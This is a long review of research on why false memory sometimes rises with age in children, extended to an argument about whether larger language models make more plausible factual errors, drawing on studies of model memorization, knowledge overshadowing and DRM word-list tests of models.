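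Castel and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. In a recognition test by Arkes and Freedman (1984), baseball experts wrongly accepted more baseball-related items than non-experts did. Baird (2003) found that business students added more business words than other students did when recalling obscure business terms. In research on medical expertise, doctors made more accurate diagnoses than interns but were worse at recalling the exact information behind them. The doctors may have remembered the conclusion and forgotten the details, much as a listener may remember the theme of a list but not its words.

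Knowledge can also help people notice what doesn't belong. In another experiment cited by Castel and colleagues, people who knew a lot about professional football were more likely than others to remember a college team included in a list of professional teams. Only someone who knew the difference would find the college team surprising. Knowledge can therefore raise *V* as well as *G*, by making exact details more memorable when they violate expectations.

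Another way to deal with differences between people is to compare each person's memory for two topics. *Knowing too much*, a University College Dublin news release, describes a study in which Ciara Greene and Anthony O'Connell asked people about events related to the topics they found most and least interesting. For each topic, three events were real and one was fictional. Twenty-five percent of participants had a false memory about the most interesting topic, compared with 10 percent for the least interesting one. Participants also had more accurate memories about the topic that interested them most.

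The same people answered about both topics, so a generally poor memory or a habit of saying yes can't explain the gap. But the researchers compared topics by interest, and interest may affect memory in ways that knowledge does not. Someone who follows a topic closely might also accept a made-up event because they assume they must have heard about it.

### Learning false facts from stories

Older children can also give more wrong answers because they learn better. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (Fazio and Marsh, 2008), children in the early school years listened to stories containing both correct and incorrect facts and later took a general knowledge test. Hearing a correct fact helped children of all ages answer the corresponding question, but only the older children repeated incorrect facts from the stories.

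The older children were better than the younger ones at remembering where the false facts came from, so the age difference probably did not arise because they mistook those facts for things they had learned elsewhere. Fazio and Marsh concluded that correct facts helped all the children because they activated knowledge the children already had, while a false fact had to be learned from the story, which the older children did better.

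These errors differ from falsely remembering *sleep*. The false facts were in the stories, so a child who repeated one had remembered it accurately but wrongly used it to answer a question about the real world. The formula does not apply, because exact memory of the story would make the error more likely. The experiment is good evidence that misleading stories can cause wrong answers, and that forgetting the source does not explain why older children gave more of them. It cannot show that greater prior knowledge was responsible, since older children might also learn new facts more easily because they pay closer attention or have better memories.

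## Conditions under which false memory falls with age

Young children are usually the most likely to remember a false detail that somebody else supplies. Otgaar and colleagues found 29 articles that compared age groups with the misinformation procedure, in which people receive false information about an event they have witnessed. In 26 of them, younger participants were more suggestible than older ones in at least one condition. Clear results in the opposite direction were rare, and one came from an experiment with slides from *Star Wars*. Two of the studies found the decline with age soon after the event but not a week later.

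### Why suggestion misleads young children more

Young children may agree with a false suggestion to please an adult, without remembering anything false. Rosendaul and colleagues describe four experiments in which 3- and 4-year-olds made more memory errors after suggestion than older children, especially 12-year-olds. The younger children still made more errors in two of these experiments that kept social pressure to a minimum. Rosendaul and colleagues conclude that the false information had altered the children's memories as well as their answers.

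Young children also have more trouble separating what they saw from what they heard. In another study Rosendaul and colleagues describe, researchers told preschoolers that a man named Sam Stone was clumsy. They later asked leading questions, such as whether he had dirtied a teddy bear on purpose or by accident, although he had done nothing to it. The 3- and 4-year-olds produced many more false memories that fit his reputation than older children did. Older children's greater knowledge of the world gave them little extra reason to make this error, because the researchers had already told the children what to expect of him. Older children also remembered sources better, which helped them avoid the error.

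### Suggestions that fit the event

Otgaar and colleagues suspected that the usual decline depends partly on which false details researchers suggest. They made videos that work like DRM lists, with many details that point to something missing. They asked 20 adults to name things related to words such as *pistol* in the context of a robbery, and used the answers to choose the details. They filmed a cafeteria robbery that included the most common answers, such as a black jacket and a hat, but no pistol. A neutral video showed a postman delivering mail. Each video omitted six items, three central to its theme and three peripheral.

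The 85 participants in the first experiment were 23 children aged 6 or 7, 30 children aged 11 or 12, and 32 adults. They watched both videos, played Tetris for three minutes and heard a recorded eyewitness account of each video. One account mentioned the six missing items and 18 real ones, while the other mentioned only real ones. After three more minutes of Tetris, they heard a list of items and judged which had appeared in the videos.

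The researchers scored false memory with *d′* ("d prime"), which corrects for a general readiness to say yes. In its standard form, this score converts each acceptance rate to *z*, a position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and a rate of 16 percent becomes about −1. The score is then:

*d′* = *z*(rate for missing items) − *z*(rate for unrelated items)

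A higher score for missing items means more false memory. Someone who accepts half the missing items and 16 percent of the unrelated ones scores about 1, while someone who accepts the two kinds equally often scores 0.

For central details of the robbery, average scores after the misleading account were 0.48 for the youngest children, 2.35 for the 11- and 12-year-olds and 4.99 for the adults. Both older groups scored significantly higher than the youngest children but did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is therefore evidence of a rise during childhood but no clear rise after that.

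The raw percentages are easier to interpret. They show how often each group accepted the missing central details:

| Video and eyewitness account | Ages 6–7 | Ages 11–12 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, misleading | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| Robbery, accurate | 42% | 37% | 33% |
| Postman, misleading | 70% | 80% | 46% |
| Postman, accurate | 79% | 65% | 49% |

After the misleading account of the robbery, the two older groups accepted almost the same percentage of missing details, although the adults' average *d′* was twice as high. The two measures can diverge partly because each video had only three missing central details, so people could easily accept none or all of them. The value of *z* is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so researchers have to substitute a finite value, which can strongly affect an average. The main age trends still held with a different substitution.

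The youngest children's 12 percent is also puzzling, because children of the same age who heard an accurate account of the robbery accepted 42 percent of the missing details. The false suggestion seems to have made the children who heard it less likely to accept those details. Only about a dozen children contributed to each figure, so chance may have exaggerated the difference.

The results were weaker for the neutral video. The average score after misinformation rose from 4.98 in the youngest children to 5.55 in the 11- and 12-year-olds, but not significantly, and the adults had fewer false memories than the 11- and 12-year-olds.

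In the second experiment, 70 children aged 4 to 12 all watched the robbery video and heard the misleading account. The average score rose from 3.50 at ages 4 to 6 to 6.16 at ages 7 to 9 and 6.94 at ages 10 to 12. This makes it less likely that the earlier rise during childhood was due to chance. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the suggestion from errors the children would have made anyway, because no group heard an accurate account.

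The third experiment tested 44 children aged 7 or 8 and 42 adults, using a new video of a bank robbery. Half of the participants heard a misleading account, and an interviewer asked the others misleading questions, such as what colour the robber's pistol was. On a test the next day, adults had higher corrected scores than children for false memories of peripheral details. The corrected scores for central details did not differ significantly, although children accepted 80 percent of the missing central details and adults 57 percent.

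The fourth experiment repeated the procedure with 158 children. False memories of peripheral details were more common in the older groups than at ages 4 and 5. False memories of central details were most common at ages 7 and 8, and the 11- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly from the youngest group. The age trend was similar with an interviewer and with a recorded account, although the researchers had expected that pressure from an interviewer might restore the usual decline with age.

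Otgaar and colleagues count developmental reversals in 12 of the 14 comparisons where they predicted one. Two of the 12 come from the postman video, where the rise in false memory with age was not significant. The experiments are good evidence that young children can lose their usual disadvantage when a false suggestion fits the event. The evidence that they then do better than older people is less consistent and is strongest for comparisons among children.

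### Themes that young children recognize

Even without suggestion, young children can have more false memories than adults if the theme is obvious. *Developmental trends in different types of spontaneous false memories* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2013) tested children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults on DRM lists and on a video with related details missing. The adults had more false memories of the lists, but the children had more of the video. A general tendency to say yes is unlikely to explain these opposite trends.

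The following year, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014) found in *The production of spontaneous false memories across childhood* that 7- and 8-year-olds also had more false memories of pictured scenes than adults did. A second experiment indicated that gist cuing (prompting people with the theme) could not explain the result. In a third, the children again had more false memories, both with scenes and with stories in which the scenes were embedded. Otgaar and colleagues concluded that the themes were easy to identify. Dewhurst and colleagues' experiment with Welsh children fits this explanation, because putting DRM words into stories also reversed the age difference in lure errors.

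The formula from the fuzzy-trace account, false memory = *G* × (1 − *V*), shows why an obvious theme could make false memory fall with age. Suppose a child and an adult both recognize the theme, so *G* is 0.80 for each. If the child's verbatim memory rejects 20 percent of lures (*V* = 0.20) and the adult's rejects 60 percent (*V* = 0.60), their rates of false memory are 0.64 and 0.32. The adult's rate is lower because greater knowledge no longer adds errors, while better verbatim memory still prevents them.

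In the table above, acceptance of missing central details also fell with age for both videos after accurate accounts, which had not suggested those details. This complicates the explanation Otgaar and colleagues gave for their 2016 results. If related details were enough to produce more false memories in older people, acceptance should have risen with age after the accurate accounts too. Perhaps older participants also remembered the misleading account better, much as older children learned more false facts from stories in Fazio and Marsh's experiment.

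The age trend also depends on how well the children know the subject, and young children know some subjects, such as a favourite show, better than older people do. Otgaar and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in their first experiment may have known more about the events in the postman video than about robberies. This could help explain why, after misinformation, they accepted 70 percent of the missing central details from the postman video but 12 percent of those from the robbery. However, nobody measured what these children knew, and the videos differed in other ways.

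More knowledge can add errors, but Rosendaul and colleagues report that young children also monitor their own memories better when they know a subject well. An expert child may therefore think of more false details but also be better at rejecting them, so the net effect has to be measured.

Making items more distinctive can prevent the usual rise in false memory with age, even if young children gain no knowledge. *Visual distinctiveness and the development of children's false memories* (Howe, 2008) tested children aged 5, 7 and 11. False memories increased with age when the DRM lists were words or colour photographs, but not when they were line drawings. The increase also disappeared when the photographs had varied coloured backgrounds, probably because a distinctive background makes it easier to remember exactly which objects appeared, which raises *V*.

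### Rejecting false memories and experiencing them vividly

In a 2008 commentary on Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci's review of developmental reversals, the psychologist Simona Ghetti proposed that people also become better with age at editing, which means recognizing that an apparent memory is probably false and rejecting it. She suggested that they also become more prone to phantom recollection, or vivid false memories. Older people might therefore reject more false memories but experience the remaining ones more vividly.

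People can sometimes edit out false events without remembering what really happened, using the reasoning in the title of *If it happened I would remember it*. Someone who hears that they once broke a leg can reject the claim because they would expect to remember such a painful event. The paper notes that researchers had extensively studied how false memories form but had paid much less attention to how children and adults reject false events.

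There is indirect evidence that editing improves with age. According to Rosendaul and colleagues, older children are better at estimating how many words they can recall, telling when they have memorized a list, and recognizing that a noisy room will interfere with studying. The ability to track where a memory came from also improves into young adulthood, then declines from about age 50. Otgaar and colleagues cite research in which such knowledge about memory protected people from accepting false information. This evidence is indirect because measures of these abilities do not count the false memories that people notice and reject.

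False memory can increase with age, a pattern called developmental reversal, even if adults are better at editing, which means rejecting lures that seem familiar. Suppose a test has 20 lures. If 8 seem familiar to a child, who rejects 2 of them, the child falsely remembers 6. If 16 seem familiar to an adult, who rejects 7 of them, the adult falsely remembers 9. The adult rejects a larger share of the familiar lures (44% versus 25%) but still has more false memories because twice as many lures seemed familiar.

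The evidence on vividness is harder to interpret. Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues (2008) write in their reply, *Understanding Developmental Reversals in False Memory*, that some data bear on Ghetti's hypothesis about phantom recollection. They distinguish how a memory feels (vague or vivid) from the kind of memory behind it (verbatim or gist). A person can therefore have a vivid false memory without any verbatim memory of the supposed event, so vividness doesn't reliably show that a memory is true.

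Editing could also make false memories look more vivid with age even if no individual memory changed. If vague false memories are easier to reject, better editing will leave a larger share of vivid ones, though their number might stay the same or even fall. To distinguish this from real growth in phantom recollection, researchers would have to measure how vivid false memories are before people reject any.

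Howe's commentary instead addressed the cause of developmental reversals. He questioned whether false memories increase with age because children learn to connect meanings across a list, and proposed that associative-activation theory explains the increase at least as well. He also named three limitations of fuzzy-trace theory and made three predictions that conflicted with it.

Brainerd and colleagues replied that the limitations did not apply and that published research contradicted all three predictions. They argued that the two theories differ mainly in their number of processes. Fuzzy-trace theory has two opposing processes, based on gist and verbatim memory, while Howe's theory, as they describe it, has only one.

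A theory with two opposing processes can more easily explain why false memory sometimes rises with age and sometimes falls. If age only strengthened associations, false memory should not fall, so a one-process theory needs a further explanation for the declines. But the reply came from one side of the dispute and did not settle it. Otgaar and colleagues, including Howe, later found that both theories could explain the reversals they found using suggested details.

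### Internal and external sources of error

Rosendaul and colleagues' 2023 framework sorts the conflicting trends by whether a false memory has an internal source, such as a lure that comes to mind when people hear a list, or an external one, such as a leading question. Young children are generally more vulnerable to external sources, while older children and adults are more vulnerable to some internal ones because they know more.

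In one study that Rosendaul and colleagues discuss, knowledge helped children remember a real event. Their preschool had to evacuate after a teacher burned popcorn. The children aged about four and a half had been through a fire drill before, but those aged about three and a half had not. Seven years later, the older group remembered the evacuation more accurately, probably in part because they had understood what was happening.

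The same understanding of cause and effect can produce false memories. After looking at a photograph of a waiter mopping up water beside a customer's table, people may later remember a photograph of the customer spilling a glass. They may well be right that the customer spilled it, but they never saw a photograph of it. Older children and adolescents make this error more often than younger children because they more readily infer the cause of the puddle.

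The framework also covers emotion and relationships. Strong emotion may lead people to rely on gist, which could put older people at a disadvantage, but young children are less able to regulate their emotions. Rosendaul and colleagues therefore allow that false memory could either rise or fall with age. They also cite research on a distressing situation in which a parent left a child in an unfamiliar room for five minutes. Younger children who were securely attached to their mothers were no more suggestible than older children.

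The framework helps identify what might affect a memory, but it is less useful for predicting the result when influences conflict. For example, a leading question about a robber's pistol is an external suggestion, which should mislead young children more, but it also fits what older people know about robberies. The framework does not weight these influences, and Rosendaul and colleagues acknowledge that the number of influences and their interactions make it hard to build a quantitative model with specific predictions.

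### What this means for child witnesses

The evidence is against a legal rule that children's memories are always less reliable than adults'. Brainerd and Reyna, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, call the law's general assumption that they are "no longer scientifically tenable". Events whose details are connected by meaning can produce more false memories in older people than in younger ones, and Brainerd and Reyna argue that such events are common in everyday life.

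A developmental reversal on word lists does not show that a six-year-old will remember a robbery more accurately than an adult. Young children often understand the themes of everyday events, and children had more false memories than adults in some of the experiments with videos and scenes. An adult who adds more false details may also remember more true ones, and so have higher net accuracy.

Most of the misinformation studies that Otgaar and colleagues reviewed found that younger children were more suggestible, so age is still relevant to a child's reliability as a witness. Their argument that age can no longer be used to predict reliability is reasonable only if it means that a court should not judge a witness by age without considering what happened and how people questioned the witness afterwards.

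They also raise the possibility of using DRM lists to measure how prone a particular witness is to spontaneous false memories, but acknowledge that almost no research has tested this use. Their results suggest that such a test would only weakly predict an individual's susceptibility to suggestion. After they controlled for age, the significant correlations between false memories of DRM lists and of the videos ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. Even at the highest correlation, one score accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other.

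Rosendaul and colleagues recommend extra care with young children, especially preschoolers, but do not think courts should dismiss their testimony because of their age. A child may discuss an alleged crime with parents, police, social workers and lawyers over many months, and may later mistake something they said for something the child saw, so it is important to establish who talked to the child and what they suggested. Coercive interrogation and false evidence can lead adults to confess falsely, so they need protection from suggestion too. And when an adult witness to a robbery remembers a gun that nobody mentioned, it is still worth asking whether the witness saw one or only expected the robber to have one.

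## The argument from children's memory to model size

The rise in associative false memory during childhood suggests a prediction about language models. It rests on five premises:

1. In people, greater knowledge increases associative false memory when exact memory does not keep pace.
2. Larger models know more than smaller ones and associate related things more strongly.
3. The exact memory of larger models does not keep pace.
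4. Errors that come from association are plausible.
5. Plausible errors escape checks.

If all five hold, and if models go wrong in roughly the way people do, larger models should make more plausible errors, and these should be harder to detect.

The experiments with children support premise 1, including its condition about exact memory. Premises 2 and 3 are about models, and researchers have tested large parts of both. Premise 4 needs its own evidence, because an error can come from association without being plausible. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The country's name presumably prompted the answer, but anyone who knows that Kim is a politician would reject it.

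### Rate and share

"More plausible errors" can mean a higher rate of plausible errors per question or a larger share of plausible errors among all errors. If a model answers *N* questions and gets *E* wrong, and *P* of those wrong answers are plausible, the rate is *P*/*N* and the share is *P*/*E*.

The share of errors that are plausible can rise even while the rate of plausible errors falls. Any improvement that mainly removes implausible errors will raise that share, whether or not association is involved.

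The rate of false memory rises with age in children, so an argument based on this finding should predict that larger models make plausible errors at a higher rate. A rise only in the share of errors that are plausible would not support that prediction.

To test these predictions, researchers would have to give a smaller and a larger model the same questions, count abstentions separately and judge plausibility without knowing which model gave which answer.

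| Claim about the larger model | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in rate | More plausible errors per 100 questions | The same number or fewer |
| Rise in share | Plausible errors make up a larger part of its errors | The same part or a smaller one |
| Harder to detect | A detector with the same information misses a larger proportion of its errors | The same proportion or a smaller one |

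A single experiment could refute the first claim and confirm the second. The third needs a separate measurement, because a detector may use clues other than plausibility.

### Whether larger models know more and associate more strongly

There is good evidence that larger models know more. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of individual computer scientists. The answers are hard to work out by reasoning, so a model must have stored them. Li compared the scores of 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy, and this log-linear relationship accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

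Newer models did not clearly hold more factual knowledge than older models of the same size. Improved training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently haven't let them store many more facts.

One of Li's filters dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This favours questions on which stronger models do better, so it probably makes the trend look tidier than it is. But the filter is unlikely to have created the trend, because earlier research that Li cites found the same log-linear pattern for rare facts within a single family of models.

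The evidence for stronger association is less direct. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares some of the same words. Suppose "Happy New" is followed by "Year" many times in the training text, while "Happy Groundhog" is followed by "Day" only a few times. If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common phrase has displaced the rare one.

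Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial text so that they could control how often each statement appeared. They then calculated a relative hallucination rate:

*R* = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt) / (how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt)

The denominator measures correct recall of the common knowledge. With the data held constant, *R* rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size across models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The trend also predicted the results for models fine-tuned (trained further) on invented facts in ordinary English, with an average error of 8 percent.

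This resembles a developmental reversal more closely than a rise in share does, because the errors themselves become more frequent for a given prompt. *R* is a ratio, so it could also rise if larger models recalled the common knowledge less well, but that would be surprising. If they recalled it at least as well, the raw number of errors must have grown. The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues built the data so that a common statement always competed with a rare one. The result therefore doesn't measure how often such competition affects ordinary questions.

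An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), also reported more of these errors in larger models. It compared five fine-tuned models, each from a different family, so their original training could explain some of the difference. The later experiments are better evidence because Zhang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on the same data. The largest models still differed in design, however.

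### Whether exact memory keeps pace

Exact memory also grows with model size. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training text. They counted a passage as memorized if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is about 25 English words. The four main models, all from the GPT-Neo family, ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the proportion memorized.

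Larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages mostly because they had memorized more, rather than because they were better at guessing how an unfamiliar passage continues. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same beginnings to GPT-2 models, which had learned from different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones.

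*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found that memorization increased nearly log-linearly with model size across 20 models from six families. However, *Shared Path* (2025), which tested multilingual models, found that the largest mT5 model reproduced less text than a smaller one, possibly because of instability.

Exact memory also improves during training. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took copies of two Pythia models from three points in their training. They continued the training with new passages inserted at fixed intervals, then measured the longest stretch of these passages that each copy could reproduce. Later copies memorized longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more after 20 exposures to a passage than the 160-million-parameter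 model did after 40.

Premise 3 is therefore wrong if it means that exact memory stays the same, but it could still be right if it means that exact memory grows too slowly to prevent an increase in errors. In the formula false memory = *G* × (1 − *V*), errors increase if *G*, the support from general knowledge, grows by a larger factor than 1 − *V* shrinks.

As a rough illustration, we can use the proportion of passages memorized as *V*. Carlini and colleagues' trend predicts that a tenfold increase in model size would raise this proportion by 19 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 59 percent would shrink 1 − *V* from 0.60 to 0.41, so *G* would have to grow by almost half before errors increased.

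That sample overrepresented text that appears many times in the training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated only that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorized at least 1 percent of the full training data. If *V* rose from 0.2 to 1 percent, exact memory would improve fivefold, but 1 − *V* would fall only from 0.998 to 0.990, so almost any growth in *G* would produce more errors. Premise 3 is more credible for material that appears only a few times in the training data than for material repeated throughout it.

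However, a model can answer a factual question without remembering the wording of any sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from memorizing a particular sentence that states it. Memory for the specific fact helps a model reject a plausible wrong answer, just as verbatim memory helps a person reject a related word that wasn't on a word list. Li's results show that memory for specific facts improves with model size.

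The analogy with children is weaker here because greater knowledge can give a model the right answer as well as a tempting wrong one. A model that knows more about Norwegian trade may also know what a particular port exported, whereas knowing more about sleep doesn't help anyone work out whether *sleep* was on a list.

Exact memory and general ability are also hard to separate in a model. Huang and colleagues compared models that had seen the inserted passages with otherwise similar models that hadn't. The models that hadn't seen them correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages the others had memorized. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model stores part of a passage and reconstructs the rest from its general command of language. Psychologists can estimate *V* and *G* separately in people, but the two may not divide so cleanly in a model.

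### Missing facts and failed recall

A model can answer a question incorrectly because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve a fact it did store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these cases apart. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text up to the point where the answer appeared. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually succeeded at either task. They then asked four questions without the surrounding text, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted the fact as known only if the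 model usually answered all four correctly.

A recall failure was a fact that a model had stored but failed to produce, even when it could write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The table shows the results for the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Facts not stored | Recall failures | Recall failures as a share of both | Stored facts that the model failed to recall |
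|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 13% | 91% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7% | 28.9% | 34% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3% | 32.8% | 48% | 51% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 58% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 87% | 11% |

Recall failures make up a growing share of all failures throughout the table, but their rate more than doubles between the two smallest Gemma models, then levels off, and is much lower in Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who looked only at the share would think recall was getting steadily worse.

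Calderon and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size helps it store facts but doesn't necessarily help it recall them. Their figures allow a more favourable reading, since the smallest Gemma model failed to recall 91 percent of the facts it had stored and the largest 41 percent. The share of all facts that were stored but not recalled rose at first because larger models stored many more facts, even though they recalled a greater proportion of them.

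In these failures, the model has related knowledge but doesn't produce the exact fact. They don't show whether its wrong answers were plausible, as the argument requires, because Calderon and colleagues classified facts by whether a model could retrieve them, not by what it answered instead. A model that failed to recall the Boardwalk might have named another Manchester club or a stadium in Brazil. These percentages also aren't error rates per question, because a fact counted as a recall failure even if the model usually got just one of the four questions wrong.

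The pattern of failures gives some support to the idea that common knowledge interferes with rare knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most visited. Overshadowing could produce this gap, but so could weaker learning of facts that appeared less often in the model's training data.

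Models also had more trouble producing the answers to reverse questions than recognizing them among four choices. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the correct association.

### Why size is an imperfect counterpart of age

Like age, model size comes with other differences, such as in training text and later training. Training text alone can greatly change how much a model memorizes. Chen and colleagues found that the proportion of training text memorized differed by up to a hundredfold between model families. StarCoder, trained only on computer code, memorized nearly 10 percent of the sampled passages, far more than some models of similar size. In the OLMo family, version 3 memorized a smaller proportion than version 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to version 3's larger training text.

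By contrast, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that newer versions of Meta's Llama typically memorized more of specific books than older versions in the same size class. Size was roughly constant in both comparisons, so something else about the training must have changed the result.

Size and data can have opposite effects on errors. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that larger models with longer training hallucinated less when the amount of data was fixed. Adding data increased the hallucination rate, since it gave a model more facts to memorize. Increasing both size and data may therefore raise errors, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on the relative strength of the two effects.

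Later training can hide knowledge or damage it. Li notes that a policy of refusing certain questions can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points, even if the model could have answered them. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about other people, before it had learned much about the new ones.

The fairest comparisons use families of models that differ in size but were trained on the same text, such as GPT-Neo and Pythia. But the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so trends within the family may not hold for today's largest models.

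### Training time as a counterpart of age

In one respect, a partly trained model is more like a child than a small model is, because training adds knowledge to a single model as experience does to a child. Zucchet and colleagues followed this process using invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. Their standard model had only about 44 million parameters, but the pattern of learning was similar at other sizes.

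The model first learned general statistics, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible using these statistics alone. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. The model began to connect particular people with their own details only after this plateau.

Hallucinations appeared at the same time as this knowledge of individuals. Zucchet and colleagues used the word for overconfident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. Before then, the model's predictions for someone outside the training data reflected how common each birthplace was, but now it began to predict specific birthplaces with unjustified confidence.

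Although this looks like knowledge producing errors, the number of wrong answers does not necessarily rise. There are many possible birthplaces, so a model forced to name one for a stranger will usually be wrong at either stage. Its confidence grows, however, so a chatbot that abstained whenever its confidence was low would answer more of these questions and make more errors. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, which might help a detector.

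The order of learning is a problem for the analogy when a model is asked about people in its training data. In children, gist memory keeps improving for longer than verbatim memory, but Zucchet and colleagues' model learned the general pattern before the individual facts. It could give a plausible birthplace before it had learned anyone's actual birthplace, and further training replaced such guesses with correct answers.

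The main experiments used biographies that gave every person equal exposure. In ordinary text, some people appear thousands of times and others once or twice, so a model may produce accurate facts about the first group while still producing plausible errors about the second.

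## Language models tested on the same word lists

Researchers have given language models the same DRM lists used with people. The model sees a list such as *bed, rest, tired* in its prompt and is then asked whether *sleep* was on it. The list is usually still in the prompt, so the model can check it, while a person has to remember it. Models tested this way accept few or no critical lures such as *sleep*. Some models accept most of them after researchers delete part of the models' memory of the prompt.

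### GPT-4.1 and two smaller models

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) closely followed the procedure used with people. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it 120 words to memorize, from eight lists of 15. It then judged whether each test word was old or new. In one condition, it solved arithmetic problems before the test, a common way to create a delay in experiments with people.

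GPT-4.1 accepted every word from the lists, with or without the arithmetic. It also accepted 11.4 percent of the critical lures and 5.3 percent of other words it had not been shown. The arithmetic probably made no difference because it does not remove the list from the prompt.

Cao and colleagues call these results highly consistent with the DRM effect in people. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller. The model accepted critical lures about 6 percentage points more often than other unstudied words, while people falsely recognize between 27 and 84 percent of critical lures in the published norms, depending on the list. The eight lists have only eight critical lures, so 11.4 percent amounts to about one accepted lure per test.

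The two smaller models in the study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), accepted every word from the lists and rejected every critical lure. GPT-4.1 is presumably much larger, though OpenAI has not published its size. The results therefore look like a developmental reversal, with more false memory in the more capable model.

The evidence for an effect of model size is very weak, however. Each small model was tested only once, because its settings made it give the same output every time. If a model accepted each lure with a probability of 11.4 percent, independently of the others, it would reject all eight in 38 percent of tests. Both small models would do so 14 percent of the time. The three models also come from different companies and differ in many ways besides size.

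The lists are also well known, so a model's training text probably includes descriptions of the DRM test that name the lures and explain their purpose. A model might then reject the lure *sleep* because it has learned about the experiment. Using new lists would avoid this problem.

### How well models remember a prompt

A person hears each word once and can't go back to it, but a language model can look up earlier parts of the prompt as it writes its answer, using a mechanism called attention. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. Some of their seven tasks directly tested exact memory for a prompt, such as repeating a string of digits, but none used a DRM list. They gave the tasks to a smaller and a larger model from each of three families and varied the wording of the instructions in thirty ways.

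| Model | Accuracy on 50 digits, in order | Accuracy on 15 digits, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 99% | 21% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 100% | 51% |

People can typically repeat about seven digits in order and five in reverse. Even the smallest of these models repeated 50 digits almost without error, so size had no visible effect on simple repetition, though it had a large effect when the models also had to rearrange the digits.

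These results help explain why models reject critical lures. In the formula false memory = *G* × (1 − *V*), *V* is close to 1 when the list stays in the prompt. Suppose that *V* is 0.99 and that a larger model's richer associations double *G* from 0.40 to 0.80. The rate of false memory then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. A test with eight lures, or even a few hundred, would be unlikely to detect that increase. Weak word lists also make increases in false memory hard to detect in experiments with children.

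Having the text in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use the right part of it. de Langis and colleagues also asked whether a letter matched the one three turns earlier. The models were right 67 to 85 percent of the time, against roughly 75 percent for people. In two of the three families the larger model did worse, by 3 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 15 for Qwen2. (The researchers ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision, which may have cost them some accuracy.)

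Exact memory for a prompt can also fail when the prompt is long and its items overlap. Cao and colleagues showed this in another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs of invented object and location names. Some names appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. The test mixed the studied pairs with 980 false ones made by recombining the same names. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with new names.

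GPT-4.1 accepted 97 percent of the studied pairs when each name appeared once and 99 percent when each appeared 20 times. Its acceptance of false pairs rose from 17 to 53 percent. Cao and colleagues also calculated how strongly the model favoured each answer:

evidence = log(probability of "old" / probability of "new")

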